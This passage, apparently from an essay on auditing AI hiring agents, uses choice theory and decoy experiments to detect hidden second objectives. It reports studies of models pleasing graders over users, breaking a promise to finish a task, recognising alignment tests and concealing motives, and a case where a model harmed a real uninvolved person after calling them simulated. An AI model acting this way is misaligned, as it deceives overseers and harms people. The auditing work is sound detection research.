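0 ≤ (x's probability before z joins) − (x's probability after) ≤ (z's probability)

Suppose an agent chooses X and Y 50 per cent of the time each, and then picks an added decoy 2 per cent of the time. Under any fixed mixture, whatever its values and weights, X and Y must each end up with between 48 and 50 per cent. A fixed mixture therefore can't reproduce a result in which Y rises to 65 per cent and X falls to 33.

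The same bound limits how far the odds can move. The table starts from an even split between X and Y.

| Newcomer's share | Lowest possible share for either candidate | Leader's share of the picks between X and Y, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 51.0% |
| 5% | 45% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 66.7% |

When Z applied to the hiring agent, Y got 62.5 per cent of the hires that went to X or Y. A fixed mixture would have had to hire Z at least 20 per cent of the time to produce that split, but the agent hired Z only 4 per cent of the time. When W, the copy of Y, applied, the agent hired it 25 per cent of the time and the odds between X and Y moved to two to one, the largest shift a fixed mixture allows at that hiring rate.

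The commercial model Jev also breaks the bound. The odds between its two original labels typically moved by a factor of at least 1.2, even when the added label got no more than 0.1 per cent of the probability. Since both original labels had at least 5 per cent, a fixed mixture could have moved the odds by a factor of at most about 1.02.

A violation of the bound also rules out the explanation that the record pools several employers with different tastes, provided the mix of employers is the same on both menus. It doesn't rule out an effect of list order, because a longer list can change how often each candidate comes first. It doesn't rule out a hidden objective either. If a decoy makes the agent more likely to choose Y under both of its objectives, the agent can violate the bound while pursuing its own objective on half its runs.

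### The direction of the shift

Many shifts stay within the bound. In experiments with people, for instance, the attraction and compromise effects change relative shares much more reliably than absolute ones. Even when a shift stays within the bound, its direction can be evidence against a mixture.

Suppose the employer cares mainly about clinical decision-making, while the agent wants to hire for patient care. The agent complies with the employer half the time. Then candidate E applies, with 1 year of clinical decision-making and 8 of patient care, which makes Y the middle option.

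| | X | Y | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's values | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent's own values | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hires in 700 runs before E applies | 350 | 350 | |
| Hires in 700 runs with E | 250 | 200 | 250 |

The agent chooses E in 200 of the runs in which it follows its own values, but in only 50 of the compliant runs. Most of the remaining runs are therefore compliant, and in those the agent favours X, so Y falls behind X. The compromise effect would have put Y ahead.

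The same thing happens whenever the ratio of the agent's own value for a candidate to the employer's value is higher for Y than for X, and higher still for E. Suleymanov shows that the odds between X and Y depend on how this ratio for the newcomer compares with the ratio for X and Y combined. The same logic applies to the decoy Z, which has less clinical experience than either rival but more patient-care experience than X. Z should therefore take more of the runs in which the agent hires for patient care, which would help X, whereas the attraction effect helps Y.

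This test assumes that the agent's own aim concerns the skills on the list. Suppose instead that the employer prefers Y by three to one, the agent prefers X's hospital group by the same margin, and the extreme newcomer also comes from that group. This is Q's case with X and Y swapped, so in 1,000 runs Y would get 325 picks and X 175. Y, the middle candidate, would pull ahead as in the compromise effect, but because of a hidden aim unrelated to being in the middle.

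### When the formula finds perfect obedience

An auditor who also knows the employer's choices can exclude more. Suppose the employer follows the Luce rule, with values of 4 for X, 4 for Y and 1 for Z, and the agent responds to decoys but has no aim of its own.

| Menu | Agent picks X, Y, Z | Employer picks X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.50, 0.50, – | 0.50, 0.50, – |
| X, Y and Z | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 |

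The formula for compliance, α, divides the agent's own instability by the composite instability. The agent's own instability is (0.40)(0.50) − (0.55)(0.50) = −0.075. The composite instability has the same two terms, plus two terms from the employer's choices, which cancel each other, so it is also −0.075. The formula gives α = 1.

That would mean the agent always chooses as the employer would, but the agent hires Y 55 per cent of the time and the employer would only 44 per cent. Suleymanov's bounded instability axiom rules this out, because it requires the agent's own instability to be strictly smaller than the composite whenever it isn't zero. The next step, recovering the agent's own values, would also require dividing by 1 − α, which is zero.

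The answer would be 1 for a shift of any size, as long as the agent matched this employer on the short menu. In the model, the agent can match the employer only by always complying or by having the same odds between X and Y as the employer. Either way, adding Z could not change those odds. Suppose the agent's choice probabilities had shifted to 0.45 for X, 0.35 for Y and 0.20 for Z. Neither X nor Y is chosen more often than before, so some fixed mixture could have produced these figures, but no mixture containing this employer's values could.

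In practice, the result may be less obviously wrong. With 1,000 runs of the agent on each menu, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.01, even if the auditor knew the employer's probabilities exactly, so it could come out at 0.99 and look like near-perfect obedience.

The auditor has to check all the axioms before believing the estimate, because a reasonable-looking α can still imply an impossible probability. If the employer's values were 6, 4 and 1, the same agent would get α = 0.95, but subtracting the employer's part would leave a negative probability of hiring X.

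### Two objectives that bargain

An agent with two objectives could look for a candidate that is acceptable under both instead of alternating between them. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) shows that this kind of bargaining can produce both the attraction effect and the compromise effect.

In their model, each objective ranks the candidates and gives each one a score, which is the number of other candidates on the menu ranked below it. Each candidate therefore has two scores, and the agent picks the candidate whose lower score is highest. Suppose the employer ranks candidates by clinical decision-making and the agent ranks them by patient care. The table gives the employer's score first.

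| Menu | X | Y | Newcomer | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | | X or Y |
| X, Y and decoy Z | 2 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 | Y |
| X, Y and extreme E | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | Y |

Adding either newcomer raises Y's lower score from 0 to 1, while X's stays at 0. If the agent breaks the first tie at random, it hires Y half the time before the newcomer is added and every time afterward. This violates the bound on fixed mixtures, even though the agent has a second objective.

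The compromise effect depends on how the agent combines the scores. If the agent added them, Y would still win when Z applied, by 3 points to X's 2, but all three candidates would tie on 2 points when E applied, so the effect would disappear.

De Clippel and Eliaz mainly interpret their model as one person balancing two criteria, such as price and quality, though they also apply it to two people bargaining. Both interpretations fit the hiring agent. The employer may have asked for both clinical skill and patient care, and the agent may be balancing them faithfully. Or the employer may have asked only for clinical skill, and the agent may have added patient care for reasons of its own. As in Suleymanov's field setting, you can't tell from the choices which ranking belongs to whom.

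### An aim that needs an excuse

An agent might also pursue its own aim only when it can justify the choice. *Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2013) models a person who picks her favorite among the options she can justify. She can justify an option if it is the best one according to at least one of her reasons. In the paper's example, she goes to a movie when the alternative is work, but she works when she could also visit a relative in hospital. Her excuse for the movie was that her work wasn't pressing. When she could visit the relative, that excuse favors the visit, so it no longer justifies the movie.

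The hiring agent could produce an apparent decoy effect in the same way. Suppose the employer accepts two reasons for a hire, strong patient care and a low salary. The agent secretly favours X, who has asked for less money than Y, so it hires X and cites the salary. Then Z applies and asks for even less. A low salary now justifies hiring Z, the agent's least preferred candidate, so the agent hires Y and cites patient care. Z has worse skills than Y and has helped Y get hired, but an auditor who suspected favouritism towards Y would be wrong, because the agent prefers X.

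This model has the same mathematical structure as the model of limited attention by Lleras and colleagues. If the agent can justify choosing an option from a long menu, it can still justify that choice after other options are removed. Lleras and colleagues likewise assume that a chooser who notices an option on a long menu still notices it after other options are removed. An agent that lost its excuse for hiring X would therefore produce the same choice data as one that stopped noticing X.

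Evidence other than choices can sometimes separate the two explanations. Cherepanov and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two on sale and bought neither. He would have bought either one if it had been the only one there. Since Schelling told the story himself, he had presumably noticed both. Similarly, if the agent discussed X's CV just before hiring Y, it probably didn't overlook X, but it may still have lacked an excuse to hire X.

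Choices that look like the use of an excuse can also fit a different motive. In a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, people tended to watch a film with a person in a wheelchair when the alternative was to watch the same film alone. When the two films were different, they tended to sit alone. The natural explanation is that they wanted to avoid the person and used the film as an excuse. Cherepanov and colleagues show that the same choices, and even a fuller set of them, could come from someone who would like to sit with that person but can't justify missing the other film. Deciding between these explanations requires an assumption about which choices people could have justified.

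### A misread menu

Kops and Tsakas can explain a complete switch from X to Y without a second objective. In their explanation, the agent always prefers Y but overlooks it until Z applies.

Their assumption that options stay in view as the menu grows means that if the agent sees Y when Y is the only applicant, it must also see Y when X applies too. Under this explanation, the agent doesn't see Y when both apply, so it can't see Y when Y applies alone and would have to recommend someone who hadn't applied. If the agent hires Y from a list containing only Y, this explanation is wrong.

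Kops and Tsakas prove in general that if an agent reads menus in this way and never chooses anything outside them, its choices can't reverse. Without the requirement that options stay in view, misreading can explain any choices from the menu, and those choices can't be used to infer the agent's preferences. For an agent that always hires someone who applied, the theory therefore either rules out reversals or allows any of them. So far it covers only agents that always make the same choice from the same menu.

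One pattern would contradict both the excuse model and the stricter misreading model. Suppose the agent hires X from the short menu, Y after Z applies, and X again after two inferior versions of X also apply. In the misreading model, the first switch implies that the agent prefers Y to X, and the second implies the opposite. In the excuse model, the first switch implies that the agent prefers X to Y. If it can justify X on the longest menu, it can also justify X on the middle one, so it should have hired X there too.

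An agent that counts pairwise wins could easily switch back and forth like this. Suppose X ties with Y and Z, Y ties with each inferior version of X, and the agent breaks ties in favour of X. It first chooses X. Adding Z gives Y one win, so the agent switches to Y. Adding two inferior versions of X then gives X two wins, so the agent switches back. The pattern would not entirely rule out excuses, because Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that a new option could restore a lost excuse, although their model doesn't allow this.

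### Why some assumption is always necessary

An auditor who is free to add objectives can explain any choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) allows different rankings to apply to different menus and proves that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain choices among N options, so three options never require more than two rankings.

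For the agent that switches from X to Y when Z applies, one ranking could be Y, X, Z and the other Z, X, Y. The second would explain why the agent hired X before Z applied, even though Z ranks first. The two rankings fit the agent's choices perfectly, although nothing suggests that it ever wanted Z.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that an explanation means less the more rankings it needs. That is a sensible rule, but it can make a simple instruction look like several objectives. If comfort always rises with price, the travel agent that had to book the most comfortable flight but never the most expensive one will always book the second most expensive. With 16 flights to choose from, explaining its bookings on every possible menu takes four rankings.

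Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't settle which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Even if an observer can predict every action, any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The hiring agent may want Y whenever Z applies and choose accordingly, it may want the opposite and always pick what it likes least, or it may want nothing and just follow a rule.

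Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these strange explanations take little more code to describe than the behaviour itself. Whatever the true explanation is, reversing both the reward and the planner gives another of about the same complexity. This simplicity argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, so it isn't a strict proof.

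Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, who manage to judge one another's motives and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that they can't get from behaviour alone. An auditor needs such assumptions too, for example that the agent isn't trying to do badly by its own standards.

An observer can infer more from an agent's choices by assuming more about how it chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning but does nearly as well as possible on average. In general, an observer can learn only which action the agent most prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the others. The observer can learn more if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. This is the Luce rule in different notation, so Suleymanov's method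 relies on much the same assumption.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make their assumptions explicit in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They used three games in which players' interests conflict, such as sharing a common resource. From each language model's choices, they estimated how much weight it gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They simultaneously estimated flaws such as short-sighted planning, repeating earlier actions and occasional lapses.

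Preferences estimated from standard tests didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games, but estimates from one game partly predicted what they did in the others. Predicting choices in a new setting is better evidence of a stable preference than fitting choices already observed. Still, a flaw missing from the researchers' list, such as a decoy effect, can be mistaken for a preference.

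### Consistent choices can serve any objective

An agent that ignores its employer's preferences can make perfectly consistent choices, and so can one that follows its employer's preferences on some menus and its own on others. Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that the hiring agent could follow. If at least one candidate meets the employer's standard, the agent hires the one the employer would like best, and if nobody does, it hires its own favourite.

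This agent has two objectives, but its choices never reverse. They fit a single ranking in which the candidates who meet the standard come first, in the employer's order, and the rest follow in the agent's order. An employer with plenty of good applicants might never see the second objective affect a choice.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains why consistency tests can't always identify a model's objective. The tests come from theorems stating that choices satisfy certain conditions exactly when some objective could account for them. One test checks whether a model's stated probabilities would let someone bet against it and be certain to win. Another checks whether its purchases at different prices could all come from maximising one set of preferences. A model that passes is behaving as if it had a coherent objective, but many objectives may fit its choices, including harmful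 ones.

Language models can do very well on such tests. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 made spending decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 out of 1 in all four areas. An agent that spent its principal's money just as consistently on its own priorities could score equally well.

Andrews proposes penalising inconsistency during training, alongside other methods that judge whether the objective is good. If developers extended this penalty to choices from menus, it might reduce decoy effects. It would also remove the shifts in odds that Suleymanov's method needs, but a second objective could remain.

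## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

An auditor who can run the agent can write applications for which a decoy effect and a loyalty to a hospital group would change the split between X and Y in different ways. With only hiring records, the auditor is limited to whoever happened to apply.

Collecting more of the usual records may not help, because if two explanations predict exactly the same records, only a new kind of observation can separate them. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) describes two customers whose agents book the same hotel, one for quiet and the other to be near a meeting. The booking platform could collect a million such bookings without learning whether its users would rather have soundproofing or transport links.

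### A two-by-two test

Suppose the auditor suspects that the agent favours a real hospital group, here called Ashby. X, who has 6 years of clinical decision-making and 3 of patient care, has never worked there. Y, who has 3 and 6, has worked both for Ashby and for a similar group called Milton. A third candidate then applies, and the auditor varies two things about this newcomer:

- The newcomer has either 2 and 5 years of the two skills, which is worse than Y on both, or 5 and 2, which is worse than X on both.
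- The newcomer currently works for either Ashby or Milton.

This gives four menus, and the auditor also runs the agent with X and Y alone. The table shows, with illustrative figures, how three kinds of agent might respond. Each figure is X's share of the hires that go to X or Y, which starts at 50 per cent.

| Newcomer | Responds to decoys | Has a second objective | Needs an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
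| Worse than Y, works for Milton | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Worse than X, works for Milton | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Worse than Y, works for Ashby | 40% | 57% | 40% |
| Worse than X, works for Ashby | 60% | 57% | 50% |

The first agent shifts towards whichever candidate is plainly better than the newcomer, regardless of the newcomer's employer. The auditor has to record which newcomer was on each list, because the two shifts cancel out when averaged. Gupta gives a similar example, in which two experimental conditions are fully informative if the researcher records which one applied and useless otherwise.

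The second agent ignores the decoys but responds to the newcomer's employer. Like the agent in the earlier example with Q, it follows the employer's values on half its runs and its own on the rest. It chooses a newcomer from Milton in about one in eleven runs of each kind, so the split between X and Y doesn't change. It values a newcomer from Ashby as much as X and Y together, so it chooses that newcomer in half the runs in which it follows its own values. X then gains relative to Y, as it did when Q applied.

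The third agent favours Ashby but acts on this only when it can appear impartial. If the newcomer is a nurse from Ashby who is worse than Y on both skills, the agent can say it turned down Ashby's own nurse for someone better. None of the other newcomers provides this excuse. The effect of one factor then depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

An agent can both have a second objective and respond to decoys. Combining the first two columns would put X's share at about 47 per cent when the Ashby newcomer is worse than Y and 67 per cent when it is worse than X. The auditor could still measure each effect by averaging over the other factor.

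It is safer to test for interactions by comparing odds than by comparing percentages. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises 50 per cent to 60, but 90 per cent only to 93, and an auditor who compared percentages could mistake that difference for an interaction. Ordinary similarity can also cause a real interaction, as shared gender did in the hiring experiments with GPT-3.5. This is why Y has worked for both groups. If Y had worked only for Ashby, a newcomer from Ashby would have resembled Y more than one from Milton did, and might have taken choices from Y for that reason alone.

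The test also assumes that the suspected aim is unrelated to the skills on the list. If the agent secretly wanted more patient care, its aim and the decoys would involve the same numbers, and an agent that bargained between its two objectives could produce the first column exactly. The auditor would then need decoys that differ in something else, such as salary and notice period.

### Checks on the other explanations

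One employer gives the same instructions throughout this test, so differences among employers can't cause a shift. Using every list order removes most position effects. The next table gives the predictions for the remaining explanations, along with two further checks. In one, the agent can still see the newcomer's file but can't hire the newcomer. In the other, irrelevant text replaces the newcomer.

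| Explanation | Newcomer worse than X instead of Y | Newcomer from Ashby instead of Milton | Newcomer visible but unavailable | Filler text instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second objective followed at random | No change | X gains | Shift disappears | No shift |
| Comparison with a decoy | Shift reverses | No change | Shift probably remains | No shift |
| Information about the job | Shift reverses | Little change | Shift remains | No shift |
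| List position or length | No change | No change | Shift may remain | Shift possible |
| Limited attention | Depends on what the agent skips | Little change | Shift may remain | Shift possible |
| Excuses | Matters only with Ashby | Matters only if worse than Y | Shift probably disappears | No shift |

Filler text can itself change a model's choice. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had language models recommend one of two matched products. When the prices were equal and one description included an added neutral factual sentence, GPT-4o chose that product almost every time. They therefore also compared two products that each had a neutral sentence, and the advantage nearly disappeared. Jev, however, tended to avoid products with one of the filler sentences, so the same filler doesn't suit every model. The auditor should try several fillers and check that none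 of them changes the split between X and Y by itself.

Replacing Ashby and Milton with invented names should remove a shift caused by loyalty to Ashby but leave a decoy effect in place. If the shift disappears, the agent might still have favoured Ashby for the hiring employer's sake, perhaps because Ashby trains its nurses well. The auditor can test this by instructing the agent to ignore past employers. A faithful agent that understood the instruction would stop favouring Ashby, while an agent with its own reasons might not.

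A second objective should appear in tasks unrelated to nurses. The auditor could ask the agent to choose a laundry service or a training course, with one option owned by Ashby. A decoy effect should appear in those tasks too, but whoever owns the options. Failing to find the objective in other tasks is weaker evidence than finding it, because some objectives that researchers have trained into models appear only in particular conversations.

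### Offering an excuse

Snyder and colleagues' film experiment compared people who had an excuse to avoid a person in a wheelchair with people who had none. *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (2016) turns this idea into a general method. It assumes that a preference people don't express openly affects a choice more when the choice involves several attributes, because the choice then reveals less about the preference. The paper suggests applying the method to racial discrimination, self-control and framing effects.

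For the hiring agent, the auditor could use three pairs of nurses:

| Nurse from Ashby | Nurse from Milton | Ashby nurse hired by an agent that needs an excuse | Ashby nurse hired by an agent that prefers clinical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 years | 6 and 3 years | 50% | 50% |
| 6 and 3 years | 3 and 6 years | 65% | 65% |
| 3 and 6 years | 6 and 3 years | 65% | 35% |

The second row alone can't distinguish the two agents. In the third row, the nurses swap skills, and only the agent with a hidden preference still favours Ashby. To favour Ashby in both rows, it must have cited clinical experience in one and patient care in the other.

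An agent that needs an excuse favours Ashby more when the candidates differ. A preference that only breaks ties, like the models' preference for a familiar skincare brand, would produce the opposite pattern, with the strongest effect in the first row.

### What the agent gives up

A difference in hiring rates doesn't show how much the agent would sacrifice for Ashby. Caruso, Rahnev and Banaji (2009), in *Using Conjoint Analysis to Detect Discrimination*, measured such a sacrifice in people. They asked 101 Bulgarian students to imagine choosing a teammate for a trivia contest with a cash prize. The possible teammates differed in education, IQ, experience with the game and body weight, which was visible only in a photograph. The researchers had altered each face to make a thin version and an overweight one, but no student saw both versions of the same face.

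The students compared 24 pairs of teammates and then rated 24 individually. From these answers, Caruso and colleagues estimated how much each attribute contributed. The students gave up about 11 IQ points, on average, to have a thin teammate. Yet when asked directly, they rated weight the least important attribute, at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 9.

The study also reports that weight accounted for at least a quarter of the variation in the students' preferences. This figure is less reliable because the four photographs showed two men and two women, so it may include reactions to gender or to particular faces. The IQ estimate combines the men and women, but it depends on the range of scores the students saw, which was only 82 to 104. It shows that the students were clearly willing to trade ability for appearance, though the number of IQ points they would give up could differ in another study.

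Buecheler and colleagues measure influence more directly, as a price increase. They add a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two matched products, then raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. A larger increase means the sentence had a stronger influence. When prices were equal, six of the changes they tested each led GPT-4o to choose the altered product at least 95 per cent of the time, so the choice rates hardly distinguished them. But the price increases needed to bring those rates down to half ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent.

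A test that looks only at choice rates can even rank a weaker influence above a stronger one. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with "Only a few left in stock" 95 per cent of the time, but stopped choosing it when the price was about 2 per cent higher. It chose a product described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72 per cent of the time, but accepted a 22 per cent higher price for the more positive wording.

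The auditor could measure how much experience the agent would give up to hire a nurse linked to Ashby. Two nurses would start with 6 years of each skill, one working for Ashby and the other for Milton, and the auditor would reduce the Ashby nurse's experience until the agent hired each nurse half the time. If the Ashby nurse had to lose two years of each skill to reach that point, the agent would be giving up far more experience than a tie-breaker could explain. Testing nurses from several other groups would show whether the agent treated Ashby differently from them.

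An agent may also give up a lot because it puts little weight on what it is giving up. When two products were identical except that one cost 10 per cent more, Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive one 44 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 1 per cent of the time. Some sentences made Nova Micro keep choosing a product at more than double the price, but that result reflects its indifference to price as much as the effect of the sentences. The auditor should therefore include two Milton nurses, one with two years less experience than the other, and check that the agent usually hires the more experienced one.

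### Pushing in both directions

The auditor can also keep the candidates the same and try to persuade the agent. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models from five families choices such as whether to save a group of young people or a group of old people. They asked each question with no cue, with a cue favouring one answer, and with a matching cue favouring the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as one about what the user would prefer.

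The cues moved the choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average across three sets of questions, while repeating the questions without a cue moved the rates by only 1 to 2.5 points. More usefully for an audit, the two cues often had unequal effects even when the model had initially shown no preference, in 44 per cent of such cases on the life-saving questions and 39 per cent on a test of social stereotypes.

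The hiring agent could be told that the employer has heard good things about nurses from Ashby or, in the matching cue, about nurses from Milton. A much stronger response to the Ashby cue would justify investigating, but unequal responses are too common to prove loyalty. They can also have a reassuring cause. On some of the stereotype questions, for example, models tended to link bad traits with low-income people but were easier to steer away from that stereotype than towards it.

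A cue can even have the opposite of its intended effect. This happened in 18 per cent of the significant effects on the life-saving questions and 11 per cent on the stereotype test, but in hardly any on the third set. When Blandfort and colleagues asked the models about a sample of these reversals, the models correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected them in 78 per cent of cases. An auditor who tried only the Ashby cue could see the agent choose Ashby less often and draw the wrong conclusion about its preference.

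### Changing what the agent believes

An agent that serves Ashby should change its choices when it learns that Ashby wants something different. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. A model that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves users as long as the grader rewards what users want.

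The researchers made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model follows the grader, its first copy will use double quotation marks more often than its second. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

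Changing one party's wishes at a time had not worked. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would support the law, so it adopted the style. The hiring agent might make a similar inference if it learned only that Ashby wanted more clinical skill, since its own employer might want the same.

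Højmark and colleagues had a model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. When the test involved opposing wishes, they found that a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, was much more sensitive to the grader than an early one.

| What the documents described | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
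|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

A developer could apply the method to the hiring agent without adding a candidate, so a decoy effect couldn't explain the result. One copy of the agent would be trained on documents saying that Ashby wants hospitals to hire for clinical skill and that the employer wants patient care, and the other on documents saying the reverse. If the agent is loyal to Ashby, the first copy should lean towards X and the second towards Y. However, outside auditors usually can't retrain an agent. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the agent may not have absorbed the documents or may fail to recall them during a complex task.

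Researchers can also change the facts of a single case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did this after Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it was testing, took harmful action against a real person uninvolved in the model's task. The model had described this person as part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulated environment, starting just before the action. They added facts indicating that the person was real and uninvolved to the model's summary of its earlier work.

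When given about four added facts and asked directly, the model usually answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person. But when allowed to carry on with the task, it continued in every observed run, even with all 16 facts. Adding an explicit instruction not to act stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. A simple factual mistake is therefore a poor explanation, because correcting it changed the model's answers but not its actions.

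This doesn't mean that the model wanted to harm anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its reasoning favoured whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, but they knew too little about its training to be sure. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the convenient conclusion that the person was simulated. If these were ordinary mistakes, some would probably have supported the conclusion that the person was real, although a bad argument is easier to notice when its conclusion is false.

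An auditor could replay a doubtful hire in the same way, first changing only the winner's employer and then adding other facts. The auditor could also ask another copy of the agent which candidate best suited the hiring employer. If it named X while the agent kept hiring Y, it would be less likely that the agent had misread the job. Finally, the auditor could count factual errors in the agent's written reasons and check whether they nearly always favoured the candidate from Ashby.

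### How many choices are enough?

Suppose the agent chooses X half the time on one menu, and the auditor wants to detect a 5-percentage-point change on another. The auditor needs about 1,570 choices from each menu to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Detecting a 10-point change takes about 390 choices from each menu.

In the two-by-two test, the auditor can pool menus, comparing the two that have a newcomer from Ashby with the two that have one from Milton. Detecting a 10-point difference this way takes about 195 choices per menu. Detecting an interaction takes more data, because it is a difference between two differences. If swapping the decoys moved the split 10 points further with Ashby newcomers than with Milton ones, the auditor would need about 780 choices per menu to detect it.

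These numbers include only the runs in which the agent hires X or Y. In the example of a second objective, the Ashby newcomer gets about 30 per cent of the hires, so 390 usable choices would take roughly 550 runs.

Running the same vacancy thousands of times gives a precise answer about only that vacancy. When Buecheler and colleagues added the same claim about best-selling products to six pairs of headphones, the extra price it could support ranged from 10 per cent to more than 26 per cent. Once each menu has a few hundred runs, the auditor will usually learn more from writing new vacancies than from adding runs.

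Searching through many possible aims also creates false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 hospital groups at the usual threshold should expect about one to look suspicious by chance. Ideally, the auditor names the suspected group before running the test. Otherwise, the auditor can use a stricter threshold. When Blandfort and colleagues did this, the share of unequal responses on the stereotype test fell from 39 to 29 per cent.

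### What a positive result is worth

Even after a statistically clear result, a hidden objective may still be unlikely if such objectives are rare. Suppose again that 2 per cent of agents have a second objective. If 90 per cent of these agents violate IIA, and 70 per cent of the others do too, an agent that violates IIA has a 2.6 per cent chance of having a second objective, only slightly higher than the 2 per cent chance before the test.

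A more specific test would do much better, even if it missed more of the agents with a second objective. Suppose the two-by-two test and its checks flag 60 per cent of agents with a second objective and 3 per cent of those without. Among 10,000 agents, they would flag 120 of the 200 with a second objective and 294 of the others, so a flagged agent would have a 29 per cent chance of having one. That would justify a closer look, although most flagged agents would not have a second objective. An agent that passed would have a 0.8 per cent chance of having one.

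These rates are illustrative. The auditor has to measure the real ones by running the test on models with a known aim and on models without one. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above users for the model trained to please users. The researchers attribute this error to that model's weak training, but the result still shows that a method can work on one kind of task and fail on another.

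Models without a second objective matter just as much, and the auditor needs many of them. If a test flags none of 30 such models, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a flagged agent's chance of having a second objective would be 11 per cent instead of 29. Some of these models should have strong decoy and position effects, because the test is most likely to flag those wrongly.

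A second test could add a lot of evidence if it had similar error rates and failed for different reasons. An agent flagged by both tests would then have an 89 per cent chance of having a second objective. Repeating the two-by-two test with more choices wouldn't have this effect, because whatever caused an error the first time would probably cause it again.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that notices the mirrored skills and matched employers may work out what the auditor is looking for. Højmark and colleagues report that when they stated the opposing preferences in the prompt, one model decided to follow the users because it expected graders to reward that. It therefore appeared faithful to users while acting on the motive the test was meant to expose. This was partly why the researchers used training to change the models' beliefs.

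Awareness of being tested can also make progress hard to measure. In a wider set of simulated tasks, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's later models took harmful action much less often than Mythos 5, but suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. The later models may have become safer, better at spotting tests, or both. An agent that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked about the purpose of the task, it identified it as an alignment test in 45 per cent.

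The opposite error is possible when a model thinks nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might have behaved differently if it had believed its actions had consequences.

If the hiring agent knew it was being tested and wanted to conceal its loyalty to Ashby, it would have a reason to ignore the newcomer's employer, but no obvious reason to suppress a decoy effect. It could then look like an ordinary context-sensitive agent. To make this less likely, the auditor can copy real requests, change only the newcomer's details and show the agent one version per session. If the agent runs on a separate copy of the employer's system and the auditor discards its decisions, no real applicant will lose a job because of the test.
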